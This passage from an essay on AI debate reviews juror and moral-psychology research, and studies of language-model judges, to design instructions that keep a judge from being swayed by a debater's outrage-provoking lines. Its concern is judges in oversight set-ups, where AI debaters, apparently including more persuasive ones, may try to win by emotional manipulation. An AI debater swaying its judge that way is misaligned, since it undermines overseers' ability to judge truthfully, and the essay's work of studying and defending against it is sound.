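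Suppose one group rates only the drug and another rates only the barriers. The drug might average 9 out of 10 and the barriers 6, but most people who saw both might still choose the barriers. Nobody in either group would notice the inconsistency, because no individual rater would have contradicted themselves.

A cost-benefit prompt may help even though a debate already presents both options, because a skilled debater will try to fill the judge's attention with one side's victims. In the Minnesota strip-search case, reminding the judges of people who weren't in front of them seems to have narrowed the gap between the student and the robber. Sunstein and colleagues' argument also supports comparing several debates. A judge who treated one child as worth ten adults in one debate and two in another would probably want to reconsider one of those verdicts, though the comparison wouldn't show which.

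Spelling out the consequences on both sides can greatly change people's verdicts. Many experiments use a dilemma in which killing one person would stop a runaway trolley from killing five. *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* (Psychonomic Society) describes an experiment that compared the conventional text with one stating all the consequences of every possible action. With the full text, the odds of accepting the sacrifice were nearly 20 times higher. If 20% of people had accepted it with the conventional text, odds 20 times higher would mean 83% accepting it with the full text.

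Some people who refused the sacrifice may therefore have been unsure what would happen without it, rather than opposed to counting lives. A's debater has a reason to say little about the 8 adults. A form that covers both options would supply what the debater left out. But it might do so equally after plain and outraged wording, and the outrage shift would then stay the same.

Information can also change only views that rest on beliefs about consequences. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on Tetlock's research, describes a survey in which 90% of people opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Tetlock wanted to know whether this opposition was pure feeling or came from beliefs about what the markets would do. Someone who opposes kidney sales because they expect the sales to harm the poor could change their mind on learning that this is false, but someone who thinks the sales are wrong in themselves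 has no such belief to correct. Likewise, a judge who mistakenly thinks that Option B saves the city money can learn otherwise from a form, but a judge who believes that children always come first would learn nothing new from it.

### Choosing without knowing whom the choice affects

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people would choose fair rules for a society if they did not know their own position in it, a condition he called a veil of ignorance. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this idea into an exercise that people can do before a moral decision.

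In one experiment, a hospital could save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off oxygen. Half the participants first imagined that they had a 1 in 10 chance of being the patient and a 9 in 10 chance of being a victim. Suttie's *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019) reports that they chose to take the patient off oxygen significantly more often than people who had not done the exercise. In another experiment, participants could give $200 of real money to an American charity that would cure one person of blindness or an Indian charity that would cure two, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. Some first imagined that they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians cured, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020). They gave to the Indian charity more often than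 those who had not done the exercise.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) tested a choice that, like the city's, involves both fairness and remaining years of life. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, a 25-year-old arrived moments later, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Some participants first imagined a 50% chance of being each patient and said what they would want for themselves. Everyone then said whether giving the ventilator to the younger patient was morally acceptable. In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of those who did the exercise said yes, compared with 53% of the others. An exact replication with 1,256 people found a smaller difference, 61% against 53%.

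In the larger study, the effect depended heavily on age.

| Age of participant | Acceptable, no exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The last figure comes from only 37 people, but the pattern suggests that the exercise mainly corrected self-interest. A debate judge usually has no personal interest to correct, so the 8-point average may overstate the exercise's effect on a judge. But the participants in the oxygen experiment were not really patients or earthquake victims, and the exercise still moved them toward saving more people. A judge would probably respond the same way and so lean toward B under either wording.

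The exercise is also confusing. In the larger ventilator study, 45% of the people who did it failed at least one comprehension question, compared with 13% of the others. The first group had to answer two questions correctly and the second only one, which explains some of the difference. The results were similar, at 61% against 53%, when Huang and colleagues included everyone in the analysis. Even so, a designer should hesitate to give judges an instruction that so many people may misunderstand.

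The exercise may make people impartial, or it may only give them a selfish reason to save the larger group. In a 2019 experiment, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could kill its one passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, and the other a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but only the first imagined an equal chance of being each person. Huang and colleagues found that the first group was more willing to have the car save the nine, which they attribute to impartial thinking.

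Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles*, object that these uneven odds bring back self-interest, because someone who is probably a pedestrian will want the car to save pedestrians. They prefer even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian. People in their experiment still placed a higher value on cars that save the larger number than on cars that protect their passengers.

For the city, the choice of odds could decide the verdict. Suppose each child has 70 years left to live and each adult 35, and the judge has an equal chance of being any of the 10 people. Option A then gives the judge an expected 0.2 × 70 = 14 more years of life, and B gives 0.8 × 35 = 28. If the judge is instead equally likely to be a child or an adult, A gives 0.5 × 70 = 35 years and B gives 0.5 × 35 = 17.5. The first version treats each person equally and the second treats each group equally, so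 whoever writes the prompt has already decided whether the number of people matters.

Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect whoever would be worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found support for Rawls in five studies with 2,508 people. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players or harvest as many trees as possible by helping players who were already well placed. In four of the studies, people who did not know their own position were more likely to choose helping the disadvantaged than people who knew it.

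The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer detectable. The study had only 235 participants, but the result hints that the wording of a prompt matters. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023), the results on self-driving cars seemed to depend on the order in which people learned about their own position.

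The veil doesn't always favor the larger total. In the city's case, a judge who wants to protect the worst off might choose the children, who stand to lose the most years. The veil may also help other people accept a verdict. *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, an article on allocating scarce medical care, notes that observers distrust decision-makers who defend their choices by the greatest total benefit, and that they accept hard compromises more readily when a perspective such as the veil expresses people's equality. This is a reason to consider the veil for public verdicts, but it is little evidence about outrage in the judge.

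### Warming up with arithmetic

Another approach is to prime calculation by giving people a task that might put them in an analytical frame of mind before an unrelated moral judgment. Researchers have tried mathematical puzzles and hard-to-read fonts. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists experiments that manipulated reasoning in these or other ways, such as time pressure or a distracting mental task. Twelve of the articles it cites found that more reasoning went with more utilitarian answers, and ten did not.

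In their own eight studies, with 4,204 people, those who reasoned better or more reflectively favored saving the larger number, and they were no less concerned about causing harm. But this difference between people doesn't show that a short exercise can make less reflective people judge as more reflective people do. The two failed attempts to repeat the effect of the Cognitive Reflection Test suggest that it can't do so reliably.

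Priming judges with arithmetic practice seems particularly pointless in a debate, because the designer can ask for the relevant numbers directly, including the 8 adults a judge might otherwise ignore.

### Why asking for reasons is not enough

If a form is too cumbersome, a designer might just ask judges to give reasons for their verdict. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski tested a similar instruction in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023). Participants judged 48 dilemmas, some after thinking about reasons for their answers and others by intuition. The dilemmas varied in whether an action's benefits exceeded its costs and whether a moral norm called for the action or forbade it. The researchers could therefore estimate how much people responded to consequences and to norms, and whether they generally preferred acting or doing nothing.

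Kara-Yakoubian reports that the three experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. In the third, another group thought carefully about their intuitions instead and did not become more sensitive to norms. Time spent deliberating did not explain the effect either. The effect seems to come from looking for reasons, and the reasons people find tend to be norms.

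A request for reasons could therefore strengthen A's "never put a price on a child," though it could also strengthen a relevant norm such as "don't hide crash tests." Participants could consider any reasons they liked, so the experiments don't show what happens when the instruction specifies consequences. The content of the instruction did matter in the Düsseldorf experiment, where people told to consider fairness during a 30-second wait punished differently from people told to consider their own profit.

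Written reasons may also have little to do with how the judge decided. *Reasons or Rationalisations* describes a study of moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgment without being able to support it. Many people condemn a harmless taboo act on the grounds that it causes harm, but few participants consistently applied, stated and endorsed that principle. A judge might likewise write "the barrier figures are unreliable" because it sounds more respectable than "B's side disgusts me."

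### A form for the city's case

A form for listing consequences would give the judge something more definite to fill in. The example below assumes that each child has 70 years left to live and each adult has 35.

| | Option A: the drug | Option B: the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $10 million | $10 million |
| People saved | 2 children | 8 adults |
| Cost per life saved | $5 million | $1.25 million |
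| Remaining years per person | 70 | 35 |
| Life-years saved | 140 | 280 |

B leads by four to one on lives and two to one on life-years. But these totals are enough to decide the case only for a judge who thinks every life, or every year of life, counts equally.

Let *w* be the number of adults who count as much as one child. The 2 children in option A are worth 2*w* adults and B is worth 8, so A is better on lives only if *w* is greater than 4. Counting the years each person has left gives *w* = 2, because a child has twice as many as an adult. A judge who votes for A needs another reason to more than double that weight. Perhaps children deserve special protection because they depend on others, or because they have had less of a life so far.

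The form can't show whether those reasons are good enough. A judge who uses a weight of 5 will vote for A and a judge who uses a weight of 3 will vote for B, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. But their disagreement is now explicit, so the debaters can argue about it. "Does one child count for more than four adults?" is still a painful question, but B's debater can answer it, unlike the remark about putting a price on children.

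The form also shows which estimate a disputed fact changes. If the judge expects the barriers to save *x* adults, A wins when the weight *w* is greater than *x*/2. If the judge believes A's story about the manufacturer and cuts the estimate from 8 adults to 4, that threshold falls from 4 to 2. Proof of hidden crash tests would lower the estimate in the same way, so judges can still respond to a real fraud. If A's story is false, B's debater can point to the line it affected.

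Anger could still affect the weight judges choose. If, for example, 40% of judges gave a child a weight above 4 after the plain wording and 58% did so after the outraged wording, the form would show that the 18-point difference came from the weights, but it would not reduce that difference. Judges could instead state the weight before they read the transcript, when neither debater has provoked them. But then the weight would not reflect any good argument in the debate for giving children more, and the debate is supposed to let judges hear such arguments.

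The form should probably omit the cost per life. The figure is accurate, but it resembles a price on a child more than any other line does, and Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that it could provoke the judge. It also adds nothing to the comparison. Both options cost $10 million, so the costs per life, $5 million and $1.25 million, differ by the same factor of four that the judge can already see in the numbers of people saved, 2 and 8. If the options had different budgets, the judge would need some measure of cost, and the risk of provoking the judge would be harder to avoid.

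### Does the form favor consequentialists?

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Many people also believe in rights and duties that limit what anyone may do to bring about a better overall outcome. They could fairly complain that a form with space only for consequences favors consequentialism before the debate starts.

The complaint has some experimental support. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, found that people's judgments depended on whether a dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences. Listing all the consequences of the trolley dilemma had a very large effect toward consequentialist answers, and the veil exercise usually pushed people the same way. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that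 their results further support consequentialist ethics. A critic could reply that the results don't provide this support if the exercise leads people to consequentialist answers because of the odds it gives them.

Defenders of the form can point out that omitting it isn't neutral either. Without it, the last thing to direct the judge's attention may be A's closing statement, which appeals to a rule. The preference for saving more people also isn't limited to consequentialists. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of lay attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, the overwhelming majority would send a lifeboat to save five people instead of one.

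But some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin to decide where the lifeboat goes, and no value of *w* represents their view. The form also has no place to record that the city had promised the drug to these 2 children, or that the barriers would go only to rich neighborhoods. Those would be serious reasons to vote for A even if 8 is more than 2, so a fairer form would have a line for them.

> Both options cost $10 million.
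>
> 1. Who would each option save, how many people would it save, and how sure are you of the number?
> 2. Would either option violate someone's rights, break a duty or treat someone unfairly? If so, who is the person, what is the act, and does the other option have the same problem?
> 3. How many adults saved would matter as much to you as one child saved? You may answer that numbers should not decide this.
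> 4. Which of these answers decides your verdict, and why?

A judge can answer the second question by citing a broken promise. The line about putting a price on children is much harder to use, because the judge has to name an act and then check whether the other option has the same problem. Option A does, since it also spends $10 million to save particular people and leaves others unsaved. But if the manufacturer had hidden crash tests, the judge could name the company and what it did.

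Only indirect evidence supports adding this question. Bartels's finding and the study of people who thought about reasons both suggest that a question about rules would draw some attention back to them. The question could backfire for the same reason. An angry judge may answer "B sells out children" and feel more certain after writing it. Asking for a named act and a comparison with the other option should make that harder, but the experiments on reasons did not require either. A tester should try the form with and without the second question, using one debate in which the outrage has no basis and another in which somebody did break a promise.

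## Why telling judges to ignore their feelings can fail, and when to instruct them

Designers should hesitate before adding a sentence such as "set your emotions aside" to a cost-benefit form, though many would do so to keep anger from influencing the answers. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (2025) notes that American jury instructions similarly tell jurors to apply the law to the facts without sympathy or passion. This caution comes from experiments in which psychologists gave such instructions to mock jurors, people who read or watch a trial and then give a verdict.

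### When an instruction to ignore something backfires

Jurgens (2018), in *How emotion regulation strategies moderate the influence of disgust sensitivity*, describes an experiment by Edwards and Bryan (1997) in which the courts' approach of telling jurors to ignore information backfired. Some mock jurors received emotionally charged information against a defendant, and others received neutral information. Even when told to ignore it, jurors who received the emotional version gave harsher verdicts than those who received the neutral one. They were also harsher than jurors who received the emotional version without the instruction.

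If debate judges reacted this way, telling them to disregard "puts a price on children" would give the line more influence and increase the outrage shift. Edwards and Bryan asked people to ignore information, which isn't quite the same as ignoring a feeling. But the line contains so little information that ignoring it is nearly the same as ignoring the anger it causes.

One explanation is rebound, the return of a thought someone has tried to suppress. In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that suppression involves two mental processes. The first is a search for something else to think about, which takes effort. The second is a check for the unwanted thought, which takes less effort but keeps the mind alert to it. When a person is busy or tired, the search falters while the checking continues. Wegner (2009) reports that people who try not to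 think of a white bear may still think of it about once a minute.

A judge working through a long technical transcript is busy in this way. The judge may also keep the line out of mind while reading but think of it again when voting. Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014), in *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation*, cite a meta-analysis which found that suppression sometimes works while people keep it up, but that the thoughts often rebound afterwards.

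The other usual explanation is reactance, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. Judges may feel that "ignore that remark" takes away part of their decision, and may reassert their freedom by giving the remark more weight. The two explanations are compatible. *Taming the white bear* (Wallaert, Ward and Mann, 2023) found that people suppressed a thought better when the researchers reduced the pressure that provokes reactance.

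Both explanations assume that people try to comply, or would if nobody pushed them. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "Biased"*, argue that people often don't want to ignore what they know. In their first two studies, most participants said they wanted to use the information. They also ran a mock trial in which police had obtained a piece of evidence illegally. Jurors were more likely to disregard it when given a more detailed explanation for excluding it, according to Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know*. A judge who thinks the remark about children is the most important sentence in the debate will need a reason to put it aside, which "set your emotions aside" doesn't provide.

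### How often do these instructions fail?

The backfire is not typical. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, collected 33 published experiments on instructions to disregard evidence or limit its use. He reports that the instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired, and that researchers hardly ever replicated a specific result. In one experiment, mock jurors ignored a police officer's testimony only if the judge had *not* told them to. This looks like reactance, but the judge's reason for excluding the testimony would have made no sense to most people, so the jurors may have been resisting an order that seemed absurd.

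Sklansky also found flaws in the experiments that make the instructions look worse than they are. Several compared jurors who were given the evidence and told to ignore it with jurors who were never given it. That comparison can show whether an instruction works perfectly, but a designer wants to know whether it works better than no instruction. Sklansky concludes that the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly. A less favorable meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), found that instructions did not effectively eliminate the influence of forbidden evidence, although giving a reason may have increased compliance.

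*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) compared four wordings in a series of preregistered experiments with 1,432 Americans. Participants listened to a deliberately ambiguous theft case. Some also heard about an illegal phone tap on which the defendant admitted taking the money. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's reported odds.

| What participants heard | Voted guilty |
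|---|---|
| No phone tap | 56% |
| Phone tap, no instruction | 94% |
| Phone tap, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Phone tap, and an explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Phone tap, and a request to make an effort because disregarding it is hard | about 75% |
| Phone tap, and an offer of 50 cents for matching the majority of people who never heard it | about 75% |

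All four wordings reduced the effect, but none came close to removing it. Engel and colleagues recruited the no-instruction group in an earlier round than the other phone-tap groups, so part of the difference could come from who took part. A recorded admission, unlike a debater's insult, is also strong evidence, so people have good reason to want to use it.

Another result from Engel and colleagues suggests that firm instructions may make people overcorrect. Hearing from a coworker that the defendant had an earlier conviction did not by itself raise the share of guilty verdicts. But when the researchers asked participants who had heard this to make an effort not to let it bias them, about 40% voted guilty, compared with 56% of people who didn't know about the conviction. The difference is not significant after a correction for multiple tests. If it is real, these jurors corrected for a bias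 they didn't have. A debate judge could likewise overcorrect against A's debater because of a provocative line that had never swayed them, which would be a serious mistake in a debate where A was right to be angry.

Adding a psychological explanation to the instruction doesn't seem to make it work. For the Defense (2016), a magazine for defense lawyers, describes an experiment based on a real case in which a man was accused of drowning his wife in the bath. Some mock jurors received the standard instructions, while others also received a warning that evidence can manipulate jurors' emotions and that emotional jurors "have less mental energy available to make decisions logically." The magazine reports that such admonitions fail, though defense lawyers have an interest in that conclusion because it helps them argue for keeping gruesome evidence out of court.

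*Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence* (McCowan, 2022) tested more ambitious instructions, written to help jurors see how their own values might affect their interpretation of the evidence. The instructions were inspired by moral foundations theory, which holds that people share a few basic moral concerns, such as purity and respect for authority, but rank them differently. In a sexual assault case with 544 participants and an assault and battery case with 509, some people read the new instructions, some read standard ones, and some read none. The new instructions failed to help jurors disregard prejudicial evidence. In most analyses, people's moral values affected their judgments whichever instructions they had read.

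McCowan mentions the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think biases affect others more than themselves. This tendency may explain why teaching people about bias does so little. A judge can agree that anger distorts other people's verdicts and still see their own anger as a fair response to what B's side did.

### Before the debate or after it?

Courts usually instruct jurors after all the evidence. *The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments* (Cush and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) tested whether this is too late, using 108 mock jurors in a simulated murder trial. The jurors saw either gruesome or neutral photographs. One group was told before the evidence to be dispassionate, another was told afterwards, and a third received no such instruction. The group instructed early interpreted the evidence more favorably to the defendant and convicted significantly less often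 than either other group.

This is the best direct evidence for instructing people early, but it isn't strong. If the groups were equal in size, only about 36 people received the early instruction, and experiments that small tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

A bigger difficulty is that the photographs did not affect verdicts or the way jurors processed the other evidence, although they increased jurors' compassion for the victim and their negative feelings about the crime. The early instruction therefore reduced convictions even though the photographs had caused no detectable bias. It may simply have made jurors more reluctant to convict, much as a form that counts lives lowers support for A under any wording.

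*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* tested an enhanced instruction about eyewitnesses on mock jurors, using a 30-to-40-minute video of a murder trial in versions with strong and weak eyewitness testimony. The instruction made jurors more skeptical in general but no better at distinguishing strong testimony from weak. It would have seemed successful to a designer who measured only convictions after weak testimony.

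No published replication has settled whether early instructions work better, and some of the wider literature suggests that later ones do. Sklansky concludes that instructions about evidence work better when they come at the end of a trial, when the judge gives a reason for them, and when jurors deliberate together. These conclusions may not conflict, because an instruction to disregard a piece of testimony makes little sense until jurors have heard it, whereas a general standard for reading evidence can come first.

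A general standard would also plausibly need to come first, because a strong emotion may affect how judges interpret even unrelated evidence. In *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, Salerno and Phalen (2020) had mock jurors judge a lawsuit by a man who had lost a leg when his car hit a guardrail. All the jurors read a description of the injury, and some also saw a picture of the severed leg. Those who saw it felt more disgust. The more disgusted jurors agreed more with the plaintiff's other evidence and less with the manufacturer's, even where the evidence had nothing to do with the injury. Jurors who interpreted the evidence this way were also more likely to find against the manufacturer.

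Something similar could happen in the city debate. A judge who gets angry at A's opening line may read B's citation of the road agency's report as an evasion. By the end, the anger may have faded, but the judge may still think B is slippery. If the instruction came then, the judge would have to correct an unknown number of small misreadings, some of which an earlier instruction might have prevented. Sklansky makes the fair point that jurors revise their picture of a case throughout a trial, so they can probably drop things from it too. But jurors can only drop what they recognize as a problem, and this judge wouldn't recognize that they had misread B's citation.

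### Reinterpreting what caused the anger

A judge using suppression tries not to react to a provocation, whereas reappraisal changes how the judge understands it, so that there is less to react to. Self-distancing is meant to lead to a new interpretation indirectly, but a judge can also look for one directly, for example by reading "puts a price on children" as a slogan.

The main evidence that reappraisal changes moral judgment is *Liberating Reason From the Passions* (Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, 2012). In the first two of its three studies, people who reappraised more made fewer intuitive moral judgments, and in the second they also deliberated longer. These are correlations, and people who reappraise a lot may be more reflective anyway. In the third study, the researchers told some participants to reappraise their reactions while watching an emotional film. Those participants later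 reacted less intensely to moral dilemmas than people who had watched the film without that instruction, and the weaker reactions led to fewer intuitive judgments.

The dilemmas were about disgusting acts, so it is uncertain whether reappraisal works as well on anger at a debater. It is also uncertain whether the judgments got better or merely less intuitive. *Gut Check* (Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea by linking reappraisal to the differences between liberals and conservatives on issues of purity, but it comes from largely the same team, so it is not an independent replication.

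Jurgens's own experiment used a task closer to a legal verdict, and its result is less encouraging. The 125 participants looked at crime scene photographs and sentenced the offenders. One group reappraised, one suppressed its emotions and one simply looked. Jurgens expected the reappraisal group to give the shortest sentences and remember the most, but found neither. The suppression group did remember less than the group that only looked. With about 42 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on sentences.

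Suppressing feelings also damages memory, which is another reason not to tell judges to do it. Jurgens cites an experiment by Richards and Gross in which people who hid their reactions to pictures of injuries remembered the accompanying information worst, and people who viewed the injuries with a forensic professional's eye remembered it best. A judge who spends the debate trying to keep calm may forget who supplied the barrier figures. Sheppes and Meiran found that reappraisal is also mentally taxing if people are told to do it when they already feel the emotion, which favors giving judges the instruction before the transcript.

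Unlike suppression, reappraisal can lead judges to explain away facts. If the manufacturer really had hidden crash tests, a judge told to see every accusation as a debating tactic would dismiss the most important fact in the case. The instruction should therefore ask judges to reinterpret a debater's wording and check the facts behind it. Brown (2011), in *The Affective Blindness of Evidence Law*, objects more broadly to any attempt to switch feelings off, arguing that emotion and reason depend on each other and that courts are wrong to treat them as opponents.

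### Having to explain the verdict to someone

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's judgments to someone else. It gives the judge a reason to be careful about acting on a feeling, without changing the feeling. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people either a film clip that made them angry or a neutral one, then had them judge unrelated negligence cases. Anger from the clip made people more punitive toward the defendants, but the effect was smaller when they expected to justify their judgments to an expert.

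This suggests that accountability could help a judge who is still angry from the previous debate. People who must justify a judgment have to find reasons for it, and an upsetting film they saw earlier doesn't give them one. Accountability may help less when the judge is angry at B's side, because the judge can justify the verdict to the expert with reasons that A's debater has already written.

How judges respond to having to justify a vote depends largely on what they know about the reviewer and whether they have already committed to a position. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) distinguishes three responses. When people know the other person's views and haven't committed themselves, they tend to adopt those views, which takes little effort. When they don't know those views, they think in more complex ways and anticipate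 objections. When they have already committed to a position, they defend it. A debate judge should therefore learn about the review before reading anything, and should not learn what the reviewer thinks about children, road barriers or either debater. Judges who were unexpectedly asked to justify their vote after casting it would mostly defend it.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, review when accountability improves judgment. Accountability can make people use more of what they read without making them better at telling what is useful. Holding debate judges accountable might therefore reduce the influence of outrage but increase the influence of padding.

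### Wording the instruction

The table lists rules for designers based on these findings. Most of the supporting evidence comes from mock jurors, and none from judges of AI debate.

| When | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | Say how to read charged language. | Weak. Cush and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment favors early instruction, but it was small and may only have made jurors reluctant to convict. |
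| Before the debate | Give a reason for the instruction. | Moderate. The meta-analysis and Dietvorst and Simonsohn agree, but Sklansky lists an experiment in which a legal explanation backfired. |
| Before the debate | Announce a review of how the judge decides. | Moderate for careful thinking. Weak for anger, and only for anger from an unrelated event. |
| Leave unsaid | "Ignore", "forget" and "set your emotions aside". | Moderate that they leave much of the influence in place. Weak that they increase it. |
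| Leave unsaid | The provocative line itself. | Weak. This follows from the theory of rebound. |
| Leave unsaid | The reviewer's opinions. | Moderate, from research on accountability in general. |
| At the verdict | Ask for each side's case in plain words. | Untested. It applies reappraisal to the wording. |
| At the verdict | Ask for the best objection to the judge's own choice. | Indirect. Research on legal reasoning suggests that considering the other side's case reduces one-sided readings. |

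The reason given for an instruction should concern how much the words prove, because people seem to find that more convincing than a rule of procedure. In an experiment that Sklansky lists, mock jurors disregarded a phone tap when they learned it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when they learned it was illegal. Making the instruction detailed may also help. In *Evaluating witness testimony* (2021), a detailed direction about false memory brought mock jurors' verdicts on a weak case into line with those of experts, while a basic direction had no detectable effect on them.

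A designer's first attempt for the city debate might read as follows.

> Warning: one side may say that the other "puts a price on children." You must ignore this remark, set your emotions aside and decide by logic alone.

The instruction gives judges A's best line before A's debater has used it, forbids a reaction without giving a reason, and implies that any anger at B's side is a mistake. A better version has two parts, and the first appears before the transcript.

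> Either side may use strong language, whether its claims are true or false, so the language is not evidence either way. If a passage makes you angry, find the factual claim behind it and check its support. If the support is good, the fact should count. After you vote, a reviewer will ask how you reached your decision. You will not know the reviewer's opinion of the case.

The second part appears after the last statement.

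> Put each side's best argument into one plain sentence. What is the strongest objection to the verdict you are about to give? Now vote for the side that the arguments and evidence in the transcript support.

When the judge restates the line about children in a plain sentence, little is left except the idea that children should come first. That idea is a legitimate reason to vote for A, and the judge can now weigh it against the 8 adults on equal terms. The claim about the manufacturer should and does remain, because it is a factual claim that the judge has to check against the road agency's report. If the manufacturer really had hidden crash tests, that fact would remain too, and the instruction doesn't require the judge to stop being angry about it.

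## Which checks carry over to language-model judges

Training a debater takes many verdicts, so the judge during training is often a weaker AI model, as it was in the Google DeepMind experiments on word limits. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, also had four models debate moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion before Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was less capable than any of the debaters. Nearly all the evidence on the four checks comes from studies of people, and it isn't obvious that any of it applies to such a judge.

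### What each check would become

A literal delay has no effect on a language model. Ten minutes after a debate ends, the model has the same parameters and receives the same transcript, including the phrase "puts a price on children". The nearest counterpart to a delay is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do in a separate thinking phase. This resembles a wait with a task more than an empty pause, because the model has to write about something, and it may well write about A's best line.

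Unlike a person, a model can't be affected by anger left over from the previous debate if each debate starts in a new conversation, because no text carries over. A designer who runs many debates in one conversation loses this advantage.

For a language-model judge, self-distancing becomes a prompt to reason as a named third person. The prompt changes the text the model continues from, whether or not the model has anything like a feeling to step back from. Only a test can show how this affects its verdicts. The accuracy and cost-benefit prompts are already written instructions, so they can stay as they are.

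Typed decision models, the cheapest AI judges, can't use most of these checks. They return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, so they can read an instruction but can't reason at length or fill in a form. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found them 37 times cheaper than language-model judges of 2026, which will make them attractive to anyone who needs a very large number of verdicts.

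### Does emotional language move a model's verdict?

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that adding an emotion to a description of disputed behavior changed the moral ratings of some small models a lot, and those of the most capable models much less. The study used 4,678 situations from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for example by cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. GPT-5.1 added an emotion to each situation, for example by putting "Feeling sadness" in front, and seven models rated how acceptable the behavior was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, one of the smallest models, by an average of 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the changes were 0.12 and 0.24.

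Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable ones. For example, a person might reasonably expect their boyfriend to take them to dinner because it's their anniversary, but not because they cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion changed which pair Llama-3.1-8B rated higher in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

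Some of that change may have come from the rating instructions, which asked the models to consider how much the added emotion changed the acceptability of the action. The emotion was also that of the person acting, so it can be relevant to the rating. Remorse tended to raise the models' ratings, and all four human raters in the study responded to it in the same way.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested the effect of defendants' statements, which are closer to a debater's speech. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases and statements of about 15 sentences in which the defendant asked for sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. Twenty models then played jurors with different political views and chose a verdict with and without the statement, making 432,000 decisions in total.

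Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. Those that changed were often worse for the defendant. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the statement made the average verdict harsher for 15 of the 20 models, with effects ranging from 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3 to 0.55 points milder for Gemini 3 Flash. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission of guilt. The statements contained factual claims as well as emotion, such as that the victim had attacked with a bottle, so emotion can't account for every change. Wu's figures also include any verdicts that would have changed if a model had answered the same question twice.

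Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found no such influence in GPT-4o. They reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and others about one who mocked the court and showed no remorse. The legal question was whether help given to an army must be specifically directed at its crimes, so the defendant's character should not have mattered. The federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o was about 6 points less likely to do so, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it mostly followed the precedent it was given.

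Newer models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran tested four that could read the whole record, each at two randomness settings. Three of the eight runs showed the judges' pattern, one showed the reverse and four showed no effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. But the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

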